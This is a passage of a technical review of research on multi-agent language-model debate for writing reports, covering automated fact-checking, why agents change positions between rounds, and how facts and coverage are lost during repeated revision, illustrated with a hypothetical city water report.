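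*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the checker less context. The system divides the report into segments and extracts statements about things such as numbers, dates, events and people. An agent that can see the full segment and the original research task then checks each statement on the web and labels it right, wrong or unknown. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the agent agreed with them on 73 percent. Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, re-examined 20 disagreements and found the agent right in 14. Its true accuracy may therefore be higher than 73 percent, although nobody re-examined the statements on which the agent and the experts had agreed.

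Working by segment lets the system check parts of a report in parallel, but an agent that sees only a segment of chapter 3 cannot notice a conflict with chapter 1. The system also seems to check only a fraction of a report's claims. Gemini's reports averaged about 52,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words, and the system extracted 87 statements from each. At the density of the investment memos described earlier, a text of that length would contain about 400 claims. Some of the difference arises because one statement can contain several atomic claims.

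Wang and colleagues have a separate model read the report and score its coverage out of ten, rather than deriving coverage from the checked statements. In their test of nine deep research agents, DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same share of statements labelled right, 76.4 and 76.6 percent. DeepSeek's reports were about a tenth as long as Gemini's and scored 5.9 for coverage, compared with 9.2 for Gemini's.

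## Why positions shift between rounds

The checkers described so far judge a fixed text. When agents write a report by debate, their positions can change in every round, and the report's thesis may change with them. Whether the report gets better or worse depends largely on why the agents changed their positions.

Suppose four agents debate what the water report should recommend, and after round 1 the thesis is "Build the dam." An agent may change its position for a good reason. For example, one agent finds flow records showing that the dam would yield only 15 million litres a day in a dry year, and the others stop supporting the dam. The new thesis is "Repair the leaks first", and the report can include the reason for the change, which a reader can check.

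An agent may also give way to the group. If three agents come to prefer repairing the leaks, the fourth may switch only because nobody else agrees with it. The thesis is again "Repair the leaks first", but the report has no new evidence for it, and the fourth agent has dropped its objection without getting an answer.

Positions may also shift because the discussion drifts from its question. The agents polish the wording, move on to how residents feel about water meters, and end with "The city needs a balanced approach to water." The thesis no longer identifies which project the council should fund, even though no agent has lost an argument.

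These examples are inferences, because none of the experiments below had agents debate the thesis of a chaptered report. The experiments used exam questions, opinion polls, short summaries and competitive debates.

### Separating persuasion from conformity

The fact that an answer changed does not show why it changed. When Shu's judges of computer programs saw one another's opinions, 260 of the 270 changed verdicts (96 percent) moved towards the majority of the other judges. Conformity could explain this, but the majority may also have had the better arguments, and some judges might have changed their verdicts without seeing the other opinions.

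In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these causes apart. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. In the first it reconsidered alone, in the second it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

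Agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. This happened in 29 percent of the cases where the agent had kept its answer alone. In other cases, the agent adopted a peer's answer only after also reading the reasoning.

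| What it took to change the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasoning as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row is the closest this experiment comes to persuasion, but slightly more agents lost a right answer that way than gained one, and the difference is small enough to be chance. A second test, on cases chosen because agents seemed easy to mislead, showed that unsound arguments can persuade. GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 64 percent of the time when the peer merely stated it and 87 percent when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument. Adding such an argument also raised the rate from 20 to 37 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

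Conforming to the majority will usually improve an agent's own answer if agents are right more often than not. But it adds no information to a majority vote, which has already counted the other agents' answers. This probably explains why individual agents were more accurate on the disputed questions after reading one another's reasoning (45.9 percent) than after reconsidering alone (42.2 percent), while the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 percent of the time in both cases. Reading the reasoning also took 57 percent more tokens than reconsidering alone.

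Agents were much more likely to end up right when more of their peers were correct. When Hao and colleagues controlled what the four peers answered, agents ended up right 14 percent of the time with one correct peer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three. If the same holds for reports, the only agent to notice the dry-year problem may well fail to convince the rest.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had groups of ten identical agents debate for three rounds. They tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the most extreme case, with Qwen2.5-7B on difficult exam questions, agents took the previous round's most common answer 85.5 percent of the time. That figure includes moves to right answers, and much of the agreement would have arisen without debate. On average, 90 percent of the team gave the same answer after debating, compared with 82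 percent after the agents had revised their answers alone. But teams were less accurate after debate, answering 60.7 percent of the questions correctly compared with 66.7 percent after revising alone, and debate used almost three times as many tokens.

Ministral-3-8B failed differently on mathematics problems. Its agents abandoned a right answer 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' responses, but agreement within the team fell, so they cannot mainly have been following the majority. Accuracy was 48.3 percent when the agents revised alone, 31.3 percent when they read solutions to unrelated problems, and 20.7 percent when they debated. Much of the damage seems to have come from having more text to read, regardless of its content, so at least in small models, some shifts result from neither persuasion nor conformity.

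### Arguing without changing position

Agents can also argue at length and keep their positions. Qian gave committees of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, 50 survey questions with no correct answer, all on political and social issues. At each turn, a member replied to a peer, labelled how much it agreed with the peer's message, and gave its current answer. The program also set a tone for each turn. It instructed members to look for common ground in friendly turns, and to test every position and agree only for a substantive reason in hostile ones. It added no instruction in neutral turns.

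Tone had a large effect on stated agreement. Depending on the committee, members strongly agreed with the peer in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies but only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without these agreement labels mostly confirmed them. Yet members of two-member committees switched their answer in only 4 to 5 percent of turns. Across committees, 92 to 97 percent of answers were the same at the end of a debate as at the start.

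Forcing one member to disagree had little effect on how often the other changed its answer. At 300 points in the mixed-model debates, Qian secretly instructed one member to oppose the message it was answering. The other member's rate of strong agreement fell from 50 to 6 percent, but it changed its answer in 7.7 percent of cases with the instruction and 6.4 percent without it.

When a member strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it always switched position in committees of one model or one model family, and switched 55 percent of the time in mixed committees. These concessions were rare, with at most 20 in each type of committee. In one, the peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member had not considered. Qian suggests that agents with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have such points to offer one another, and that giving them different information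 or tools might help more than using different models.

An answer can also stay the same while support for it weakens. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B still gave nearly all its probability to its chosen option, but its rating of its own earlier statement of its position usually dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". Another model, Inkling, barely changed its rating.

Qian's members seem much steadier than Hao and colleagues' agents, but the two results are hard to compare. The models differ, and Hao and colleagues tested only questions on which the agents disagreed, while Qian's members agreed with most of what they read even in neutral turns. When agents debate a report, a transcript full of objections is probably poor evidence that anyone reconsidered the thesis. In the mixed committees, nearly half of the outright concessions left the answer unchanged. An agent drafting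 the water report might likewise concede that the dam fails in a dry year and still recommend it.

### Same answer, different reasons

Agents that all settle on the same thesis may hold it for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang (2026) illustrate this in *The Consistency Illusion* with three agents that all recommend atropine, a drug for an abnormally slow heartbeat. One explains that it stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. A vote would be unanimous, though at most one of these explanations can be right.

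Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer about 1,000 medical questions before and after one round of debate. They compared the reasoning only of agents that chose the same answer. For each step in one agent's reasoning, a program found the closest step in the other's, measured how similar the two were in meaning, and checked whether they contradicted each other. On MedThink-Bench, the more open-ended of the two question sets, debate cut the share of contradictory pairs from 14.4 to 5.4 percent, but average similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. The agents seem to have deleted the steps that clashed without replacing them with shared ones. The share of expert-listed points that their reasoning covered was also 8.6 percentage points lower than for agents that never debated.

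The drop in contradictions is less certain than the drop in similarity. The comparison leaves out questions on which no two agents gave the same answer, and these rose from 6 percent of the MedThink-Bench questions to 14 percent after debate. If they counted as fully contradictory, the debated answers would contain more contradictions than the independent ones. On MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions, the change in overall alignment was negligible. The effect was much larger with Llama 3.3 70B, but that test had only 100 questions.

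Agreeing for different reasons matters more in a report than in an exam answer, because a report has to include its reasons. If three agents agree to "repair the leaks first" because it is cheaper, because it is faster and because the river is about to run dry, their chapters may support the same thesis with conflicting assumptions. The agreement may also be fragile, because if one of those reasons is refuted in a later round, the agent that relied on it could change sides while the others do not. Both points are inferences, since Wang and Yang tested only multiple-choice questions.

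### Sliding off the question

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, use the term "problem drift" for a debate whose solutions get worse as the agents move away from the original task. In their main experiments, three Llama 3.1-70B agents with expert personas discussed each problem for seven rounds and voted on a solution after every round. A metric M scores each solution from 0 to 1 against a reference answer y. If ŷᵣ is the solution after round r, the change in that round is

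FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷᵣ, y) − M(ŷᵣ₋₁, y).

A debate has drifted if the changes in score between rounds add up to less than zero. The intermediate scores cancel out, so the sum is the last score minus the first. A summary that scores 0.80, then 0.82, then 0.77 has drifted by 0.03.

Becker and colleagues tested ten tasks. Counting drift at any point in a debate, they report rates of 76 to 89 percent for the three generative tasks (paraphrasing, translating and summarising) and 7 to 21 percent for tasks they call high-complexity. Their detailed results give 74.6 percent for summarising, slightly below that range, and the 21 percent is for an instruction-following test. The next table compares the solution after the final round with the first one.

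| Task | Ended worse | Ended better |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| Summarising | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| Following instructions | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Six sets of questions with fixed answers | 4.7–8.7% | 3.7–8.1% |

The gap between generative and other tasks is partly an effect of the scoring. On a question with a fixed answer, drift means that a right answer became wrong. Generative tasks are scored by similarity to a reference text, and any fall in the score counts as drift, even a slight one caused by changing a few words. If rewording moved scores up and down at random, about half of the debates would end lower. The results for translating and paraphrasing are clearly worse than that, so chance alone doesn't explain them. But many of the losses are small, and a text can become less like the reference without becoming worse.

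The score also cannot show why a debate got worse, because it falls in the same way whether an agent gives in to a wrong majority or the discussion wanders off topic. Eight experts therefore read excerpts from 170 drifting debates, each covering the round in which the score fell and the one before it. They could name several problems per excerpt. The most common were lack of progress (60 debates), low-quality feedback (45) and lack of clarity (43), which includes overanalysis and insignificant changes. Only 35 debates were placed in the category that includes going off topic or ignoring instructions. The experts found none of the listed problems in 29 debates.

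Agents can change an answer after they have agreed on it, though repeating the discussion does not change it by itself. Becker and colleagues found that agents first agreed within two rounds in 99 percent of debates. When five or more rounds remained, they tended to suggest small changes to the settled solution, which made it worse. A thesis is more like the generative tasks in that study than like an exam answer, so it could plausibly weaken in the same way, from "Build the dam" to "Consider the dam" to "Keep the dam under review".

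Among debates that drifted, 45 percent of those on ethical questions regained their earlier score, but only 9 percent of those on translation did. To help debates recover, Becker and colleagues built a detector in which the same model compares the solutions from two successive rounds. On MMLU-Pro, it caught 57 percent of drift, but only 15 percent of the cases it flagged were actual drift.

In one test of repair, the program used the answer key to detect drift. Without repair, 49 of 373 debates drifted. Adding an agent that gave feedback on the discussion reduced this to about 40, and rerunning the bad round reduced it to about 36. The paper's headline figure, a 31 percent reduction in drift from feedback, is for weaker agents. When the program used the detector instead of the answer key, feedback cut Qwen2-7B's accuracy loss over seven rounds from 3.7 points to 0.1. With Llama, rerunning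 rounds cut the loss from 4.7 points to 2.6. In both cases, accuracy was still no higher at the end of the long debate than at the start, so stopping earlier would have used less compute and been at least as accurate on average.

### Assigned stances and remembered arguments

Starting agents on opposite sides can keep them from agreeing too early. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to judge whether everything in a summary follows from its source document. Four agents debate for up to three rounds. Two start with an assigned belief that the summary is faithful and two with an assigned belief that it is unfaithful, regardless of what they would have concluded themselves. They may change sides as they argue. If they still disagree at the end, separate judges decide.

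This table compares Llama 3 70B debates with and without assigned stances. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries.

| Summaries of | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful summaries missed | Faithful summaries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings | 69.1 → 75.1% | 58 → 27% | 4 → 25% |
| Interviews | 63.1 → 66.6% | 72 → 51% | 1 → 16% |
| News (CNN) | 60.3 → 66.9% | 79 → 56% | 1 → 5% |
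| News (XSum) | 70.2 → 75.1% | 50 → 25% | 10 → 31% |

The debates with assigned stances missed far fewer errors but rejected many more good summaries. On XSum, the error rates imply a balanced accuracy of about 72 percent, so the true gain there may be smaller. Without assigned stances, debate was about as accurate as a vote among repeated samples of one model. Running three separate debates and pooling the agents' votes halved the false alarm rate on council meetings, to 12 percent, and raised the share of missed errors only to 30 percent.

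The agents' arbitrary starting positions also influenced the verdict. On the interviews, with five agents in each of three debates, the system missed 37 percent of unfaithful summaries when three of the five agents started out against the summary, and 72 percent when three started out in favour. For this reason, a debate over the water report's thesis would probably need equal numbers of agents starting on each side.

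Positions that don't change can be informative too, because they may show that a claim is ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues treated a summary sentence as ambiguous if no agent had changed sides after three rounds. This identified ambiguous sentences with 66 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50. A model that read the agents' arguments reached 71 percent. In the water report, if agents keep disagreeing about whether the dam is the best project, one side might be using "best" to refer to volume and the other to cost.

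*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different problem of how an agent can hold one position through a long exchange. Its system writes speeches for competitive debates, drawing on a searchable store of arguments from earlier debates, each labelled by type (such as expert opinion or analogy) and graded for quality. Before each speech, one agent lists the contradictions and unsupported assumptions in everything the opponent has said so far. The system then retrieves relevant past arguments, writes the speech, and checks that it supports the assigned side or rebuts the other.

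In tests on 32 debates that were not in the store, R-Debater scored higher than strong language models without this machinery, both on single speeches and over whole debates. Twenty experienced debaters preferred its debates in more than 75 percent of paired comparisons. This is decent evidence that a record of arguments helps a system stay on one side over many turns, as a report must from chapter to chapter. But the task assigns the side, and the system is supposed to keep defending it even if the opponent is right.

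### The price of a fixed stance

An agent that never changes its position is perfectly consistent, but nobody can correct it. By Hao and colleagues' counts, their agents would have kept 295 right answers and missed 349 corrections if they had refused every change classed as strict conformity. Refusing the changes that needed a peer's reasoning would have kept 166 right answers and missed 146 corrections.

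Hao and colleagues also tested a milder form of resistance. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted the top fifth to think independently. In that group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and corrections by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be chance. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that had started with a right answer and were at high risk of losing it, the prompt raised those agents' accuracy by 14.6 points. Resistance can therefore help agents a lot when they are right, but in a real debate there is no answer key to identify them.

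A compromise is to let agents change their answers only for a stated reason. Wang and Yang tested this with a prompt requiring each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact, and to agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others. An agent may change its answer only if a peer offers a more compelling fact or it finds an error in its own reasoning. With this prompt, the agents' reasoning became more similar during debate instead of less, with average similarity on MedThink-Bench rising from 0.836 to 0.914. The prompt also recovered 5.4 of the 8.6 points of expert coverage that ordinary debate had lost. However, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, although both differences could be chance.

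The objection therefore stands against a fixed stance, and stating reasons has not yet been shown to answer it. A check on whether the reasons are true seems to be missing. This check may be easier in reports, because many of the reasons behind a thesis are facts that someone can look up. A system could store the thesis with its supporting evidence and reopen it only when an agent produces a new source or identifies a specific mistake, and another agent verifies it. In the water report, the dry-year flow records would be grounds for reopening the thesis, but three agents repeating that they prefer the leaks would not. If the thesis changed, the system would have to revise every chapter that relied on the old one. This design is extrapolated from results on short answers, and none of these studies tested it on a report.

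## Why facts and topics drop out during revision

Agents that revise a text over several rounds lose many facts, including facts that nobody disputed, because a missing fact is hard to notice. A reader who compares two drafts can usually see that the thesis has changed, but the new draft can be fluent, consistent and entirely true without a fact that was in the old one.

### How an undisputed fact disappears

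Chapter 2 of the water report says that the city takes some of its water from two wellfields. Suppose three agents revise the report while arguing about the dam. Each agent has to answer the others' objections in about the same space, so it has to cut something. None of the objections concerns the wellfields, so the debate gives the agents no reason to keep them. If a new version leaves them out and the next round starts from that version, the fact is permanently lost, even though the wells might matter a great deal in a dry summer.

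Small losses in each rewrite add up. If every fact has a 90 percent chance of surviving one rewrite, only about 73 percent (0.9³) survive three. The rewards described earlier do nothing to prevent this, because an agent doesn't persuade a peer or a judge by repeating what everyone already accepts.

Critics don't make up for the losses either, because they mostly respond to what is on the page. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) formalizes this argument. Suppose a reviewer could ask whether any given topic belongs in the report and always get the right answer. The reviewer could find everything that should not be there, but could not establish that the report is complete, because they might never think to ask about a missing topic. This applies to both people and models. A reviewer can guess at missing topics, but in the paper's experiments such guesses did not recover omissions with usable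 precision.

Language models also overlook omissions when they have the source text to check against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note that summarised it. Some notes had one fact added or altered, and others had one fact removed that was still in the transcript. The test was whether a judge scored the flawed note below a correct version of the same note, which would happen half the time by guessing. Judges of eight designs passed in 79 to 94 percent of cases when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when one was missing. Asking the judge eight times and averaging its scores helped only a little. The judges answered without extended reasoning, which may have made them less accurate.

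### Following facts through a discussion

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced individual facts through discussions among agents. Their test, DELIBTRACE, uses 710 ethics cases and 1,044 news cases. The ethics cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and include only posts on which human readers disagreed. For each news story, GPT-5 wrote a yes-or-no question that people might argue about.

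GPT-5 also split each case into atomic facts, about 12 for an ethics case and 16 for a news story. It labelled a fact critical if leaving it out could change how someone understands or judges the issue. About eight facts per case were critical. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each missing some facts. Each agent received one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and wrote a post that mentioned every fact in its set. In each of three rounds, the agents read other agents' posts and rewrote their own. Wan and colleagues compared three communication patterns: every agent reading every other, a chain in which agents read only their neighbours, and a branching tree.

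The retention after round j is

|F₀ ∩ Fⱼ| / |F₀ ∪ Fⱼ|,

where F₀ is the set of facts that the agents held between them at the start, and Fⱼ is the set that at least one agent still states after round j. GPT-5 compares each post only with the original list, so Fⱼ cannot contain anything new, and the formula is simply the share of facts that survive. The table gives this share for critical facts. Every agent read every other, except in the column for the chain.

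| Model | News, round 1 | News, round 2 | News, round 3 | News in a chain, round 3 | Ethics, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 78.3% |

On the news cases, GPT-4.1 lost about a third of its remaining critical facts in each of the first two rounds and a quarter in the third. A typical case began with eight critical facts and ended with two or three. Qwen 3.5 lost far fewer, but still more than a quarter overall. Both models lost a larger share of the other facts, although the distinction between critical and other facts is not clear-cut. When people chose which of two facts was critical, they agreed with GPT-5 about 77 percent of the time.

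Wan and colleagues also calculate retention for each agent separately, comparing its latest post with the facts it started with. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agents kept only 14.5 percent of critical facts in the fully connected news discussions. That figure exaggerates the loss, because an agent's score also falls when it learns new facts. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and picks up four more from its peers would score 4/8, or 50 percent.

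One ethics case concerns a woman who had repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport and now planned to let him miss their holiday. An agent's first post mentioned that the couple had been together for over a year and that the passport had expired in May 2018. Its last post left out both details and referred only to "numerous reminders" and healthy boundaries. The agent had also gone from calling the woman wrong to saying that her choice wasn't wrong. Across the cases, the surviving facts tended to be somewhat more general than the lost ones. On GPT-5's ratings from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly abstract), the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost facts 2.33.

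The facts that survive revision can be true and still mislead readers. Wan and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the facts that at least one agent kept would seriously mislead someone about the original story. The share of news cases judged seriously misleading rose from 34 percent after round 1 to 58 percent after round 3. For the ethics cases, it rose from 31 to 65 percent.

It is less clear whether the losses also lead to wrong verdicts. The researchers selected ethics cases that had a nearly unanimous human verdict and that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. The agents' majority was wrong in 19.2 percent of these cases, but because of this selection, the group could only match the single model or do worse. The assigned answers may also have pulled some groups towards the wrong verdict.

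### Stances, and attempts to stop the loss

DELIBTRACE measures the spread of positions by stance entropy. If p(θ) is the share of agents with stance θ, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

with the sum taken over "yes" and "no". Four agents split two against two have an entropy of 1, the maximum. A split of three to one gives 0.81, and unanimity gives 0. In the GPT-4.1 discussions, entropy fell steadily from round to round, in both kinds of case and all three communication patterns. It was also much lower than in discussions among real people.

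Entropy also falls when agents find a good answer together, but here the agents seem to have drifted back towards the opinion their model already had. In 59 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model and the pattern, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Some drift is unsurprising, because the program had assigned the initial stances regardless of what the model would have concluded. The measure also counts every post as "yes" or "no", so it misses agents that only become less certain.

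Agents can lose facts during revision even when their positions don't converge, so conformity alone doesn't explain the loss. When Wan and colleagues instructed agents to be stubborn, positions stayed much more varied, but the agents still lost nearly as many facts as before. Instructing them to be open-minded also made little difference to how many facts they lost. An agent can defend the same conclusion in every round while giving less and less evidence for it.

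Mixing different models may have done very little to preserve facts. On the news cases, a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7 percent of critical facts, while a group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent. However, the average of those last three models' separate results is 56.2 percent, and using Qwen 3.5 for every agent would have kept more than the mixed group did.

The thinner the shared evidence, the easier it may be for a false claim to take hold. In another test, one agent received invented misinformation about the news story, while the rest had true facts. The misinformation appeared in 58.9 percent of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every invented item when it could read the whole article. Retention of critical facts fell to 19.3 percent. (The paper compares this with 46.5 percent, but that is its result for ethics cases; the corresponding news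 figure is 32.2 percent.)

### Were the agents asked to keep their facts?

Counting every unrepeated fact as lost is partly fair, because agents had instructions in each round to keep their known facts "as much as possible" and to keep the details of the event. But people in a conversation do not restate everything they know, and the agents also had to write one coherent, natural paragraph, as if by someone on social media. The prompt for the first post was stricter and required the agent to mention all its facts. An agent that followed the later instructions sensibly would still have had to leave things out.

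The later prompts contained only the agent's previous post and its peers' posts, not the original list of facts. Once a fact had dropped out of the posts an agent could see, the agent had no way to recover it. A system that included the list in every prompt might lose far fewer facts.

In a control condition, GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their own posts three times without seeing anyone else's and lost 19.2 percentage points of critical facts on the news cases. Agents that also read one another's posts lost 67.8 points. Both groups rewrote the same number of times, so the instructions cannot explain the whole loss. Rewriting alone accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of it.

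Why the exchange did so much damage is less certain. Agents may have aligned their accounts with one another, or they may have run out of room because their paragraph also had to address several other agents' arguments. A control in which agents read unrelated posts would help distinguish these explanations. How much each model tends to write probably matters too. When asked to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 3.5 133 and Gemini 3 146. GPT-4.1 wrote the least and lost the most facts, but Gemini lost more than Qwen despite writing more.

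The rest of the objection depends on what the debate is meant to produce. If it is meant to produce a yes or a no, it is perhaps enough for an agent to mention a fact in round 1, since anyone can look it up in the transcript. If it is meant to produce the text from the last round, readers will never see a fact that was dropped in an earlier round.

Agents debating short-answer questions can also abandon correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna examined 100 questions that teams of Ministral agents answered correctly when the agents revised alone but incorrectly after debate. In 96 of them, at least one agent had the right answer in the first round of debate, and in 56 a majority did. With Qwen, the share of questions for which at least one agent had the right answer rose to 66.3 percent in round 2 and fell to 64.5 percent in round 3, while with Llama it kept rising slightly.

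### What happens when agents revise a report

DELIBTRACE tests paragraphs, while *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests revision of full research reports with a benchmark called MR DRE. In MR DRE, a deep research agent writes a report, receives one comment from a simulated user, and revises the report. The benchmark involves no debate, but an agent that accepts a peer's criticism in a debate over a report faces much the same task.

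Experts had written a list of criteria for each question, averaging between 13 and 26 depending on the dataset. A model judge scores the report 1 on a criterion it covers fully, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The comment might request one missing item, ask for a change of format such as a glossary, or just tell the agent to reflect and revise. The break rate is then

(criteria whose score fell) / (criteria that scored above 0 before the revision).

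Suppose a report has 20 equally important criteria. The first draft covers 11 fully and 4 partly and misses 5, so its coverage is (11 + 2)/20 = 65 percent. The user asks for one of the missing items, and the agent adds it in full. In the same revision, two criteria drop from full to partial coverage and a third drops from full coverage to none. The agent has done what the user asked, but it now covers 3 of the original 15 criteria less well, a break rate of 20 percent. The score gains 1 point and loses 2, so coverage falls to 12/20, or 60 percent.

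The five agents carried out over 90 percent of the requested edits overall, but each damaged between 16 and 28 percent of what it had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of comment. Requests for content did the most harm, damaging 31 percent. Requests about format damaged 21 percent, even though they should have left the content alone. For example, when a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, the revised version dropped a whole paragraph about the company's move to the stock market.

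Revision also removed citations. After being told to reflect on its report, Perplexity's agent returned a version with no citations 68 percent of the time.

Two of the researchers checked the judge's scores for 30 broken criteria, before and after revision, and agreed with about 96 percent of them, though some of these breaks could still be noise in the scoring. A more serious limit is that most of the agents ran on fairly small models. OpenAI's larger o3 deep research agent had a break rate of 19.1 percent when asked for missing content, though only on ten questions.

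Repeated revision did not fix the problem. In a smaller test with 75 questions, the agents received three successive requests for missing content. Break rates were still around 20 to 30 percent in the last revision, although three of the five agents had improved. Agents also undid their own earlier repairs. Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90 percent of the requests made so far after the first revision, but only 66 percent after the third, even though the earlier comments were still in its prompt. Putting several requests into one comment raised coverage and lowered the break rate, which is some reason to collect objections and revise once instead of rewriting the report after each one.

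Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a plan of specific edits. In the other, a separate model, chosen for following instructions well, revised the text. The table shows the results when users asked for missing content. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support.

| Agent and method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in citation faithfulness |
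|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no remedy | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, no remedy | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

Narrower edits protect content. A separate reviser cut the break rate by more than half for both agents, but its reports had the largest drop in citation faithfulness, so the facts it kept or added were more often badly sourced.

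Stronger models may distort content more than they delete it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) had 19 models edit a document and then reverse the edit, ten times in a row. A perfect editor would end up with the original. The three best models, including GPT 5.4, degraded 25 percent of the content on average. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. About 80 percent of the damage came from a few large failures rather than a gradual buildup of small errors.

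This difference matters for debate because a corrupted figure is still on the page, where a critic can find and challenge it. The rates will soon be out of date, since GPT-4o preserved 14.7 percent of the content in this test and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5 percent.

### Removing errors and keeping content

Criticism can improve one part of a text while the rewriting harms another. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 90 of them true, on a subject where a good report would contain 120 true claims. In every round, critics remove half of the remaining false claims, and the rewrite drops a tenth of the remaining true ones. Qwen 3.5 lost critical facts at a similar average rate per round in the news discussions.

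| | True claims | False claims | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 90 | 10 | 90% | 75% |
| After round 1 | 81 | 5 | 94% | 68% |
| After round 2 | 73 | 2.5 | 97% | 61% |
| After round 3 | 66 | 1.3 | 98% | 55% |

Later rounds help less because fewer errors remain to be removed, while true claims keep disappearing at nearly the same pace. The third round raises precision by about one point and lowers coverage by six. Someone who measured only precision would still see a reason to run a fourth round. A measure such as weighted recall would show the loss, provided its reference list included the lost claims.

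In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) found signs of this trade-off in technical documents. DeepSeek v4 Pro writes a proposal, and two other models review it. One plays devil's advocate about the engineering, and the other looks for ways the system could crash, lose data or be insecure. If the writer rejects a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that made it settles the dispute. The writer then revises the proposal, and the process runs for two rounds.

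The full system's total score was 27.6 percent higher than that of DeepSeek alone on a security audit, but 7.5 percent lower on requirements analysis, where the document has to cover everything a client asked for. The completeness score for requirements analysis fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. The text also became 17 percent shorter on average. The devil's advocate had recommended cutting necessary parts, such as a module for real-time sentiment analysis. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial review favours precision over recall.

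The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. The experiment had one task of each type and five runs for each combination of task and system. Both models that scored the documents had also taken part, DeepSeek as writer and the other as reviewer. Across all five tasks, DeepSeek's scores showed an improvement of 10.1 percent, while the other model's showed only 2.7 percent, a change that is not statistically significant. The reviewers also saw only 3,000 characters of each proposal, roughly 500 words. A reviewer with so little of the text cannot tell whether the rest covers a requirement, and may recommend cutting a part whose purpose the writer explains later.

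The security audit is also an exception to the supposed rule, because its completeness score rose by 1.6 points. A security reviewer has a fairly standard list of things to check, such as encryption and authentication, and can notice when one is missing, while a devil's advocate told to challenge the design has no such list. What critics look for may therefore matter more than whether they are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues tried telling the engineering reviewer to identify missing requirements instead of challenging existing ones. This narrowed the gap, but the system still did worse than DeepSeek alone.

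The same trade-off applies to debates about what to include. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debate whether a document is relevant to a search query. When debates went beyond two rounds, the agents tended to wrongly judge the remaining unclear cases "irrelevant", which lowered recall of relevant documents. If agents chose a report's sources this way, longer debates could exclude relevant material before drafting began.

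### Finding what a single reader misses

Asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one. The best ordinary judge that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of correct notes, which is little better than chance. A system that listed and checked the facts in separate steps flagged 24.6 and 2.7 percent. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9 and 6.2 percent, but still missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes.

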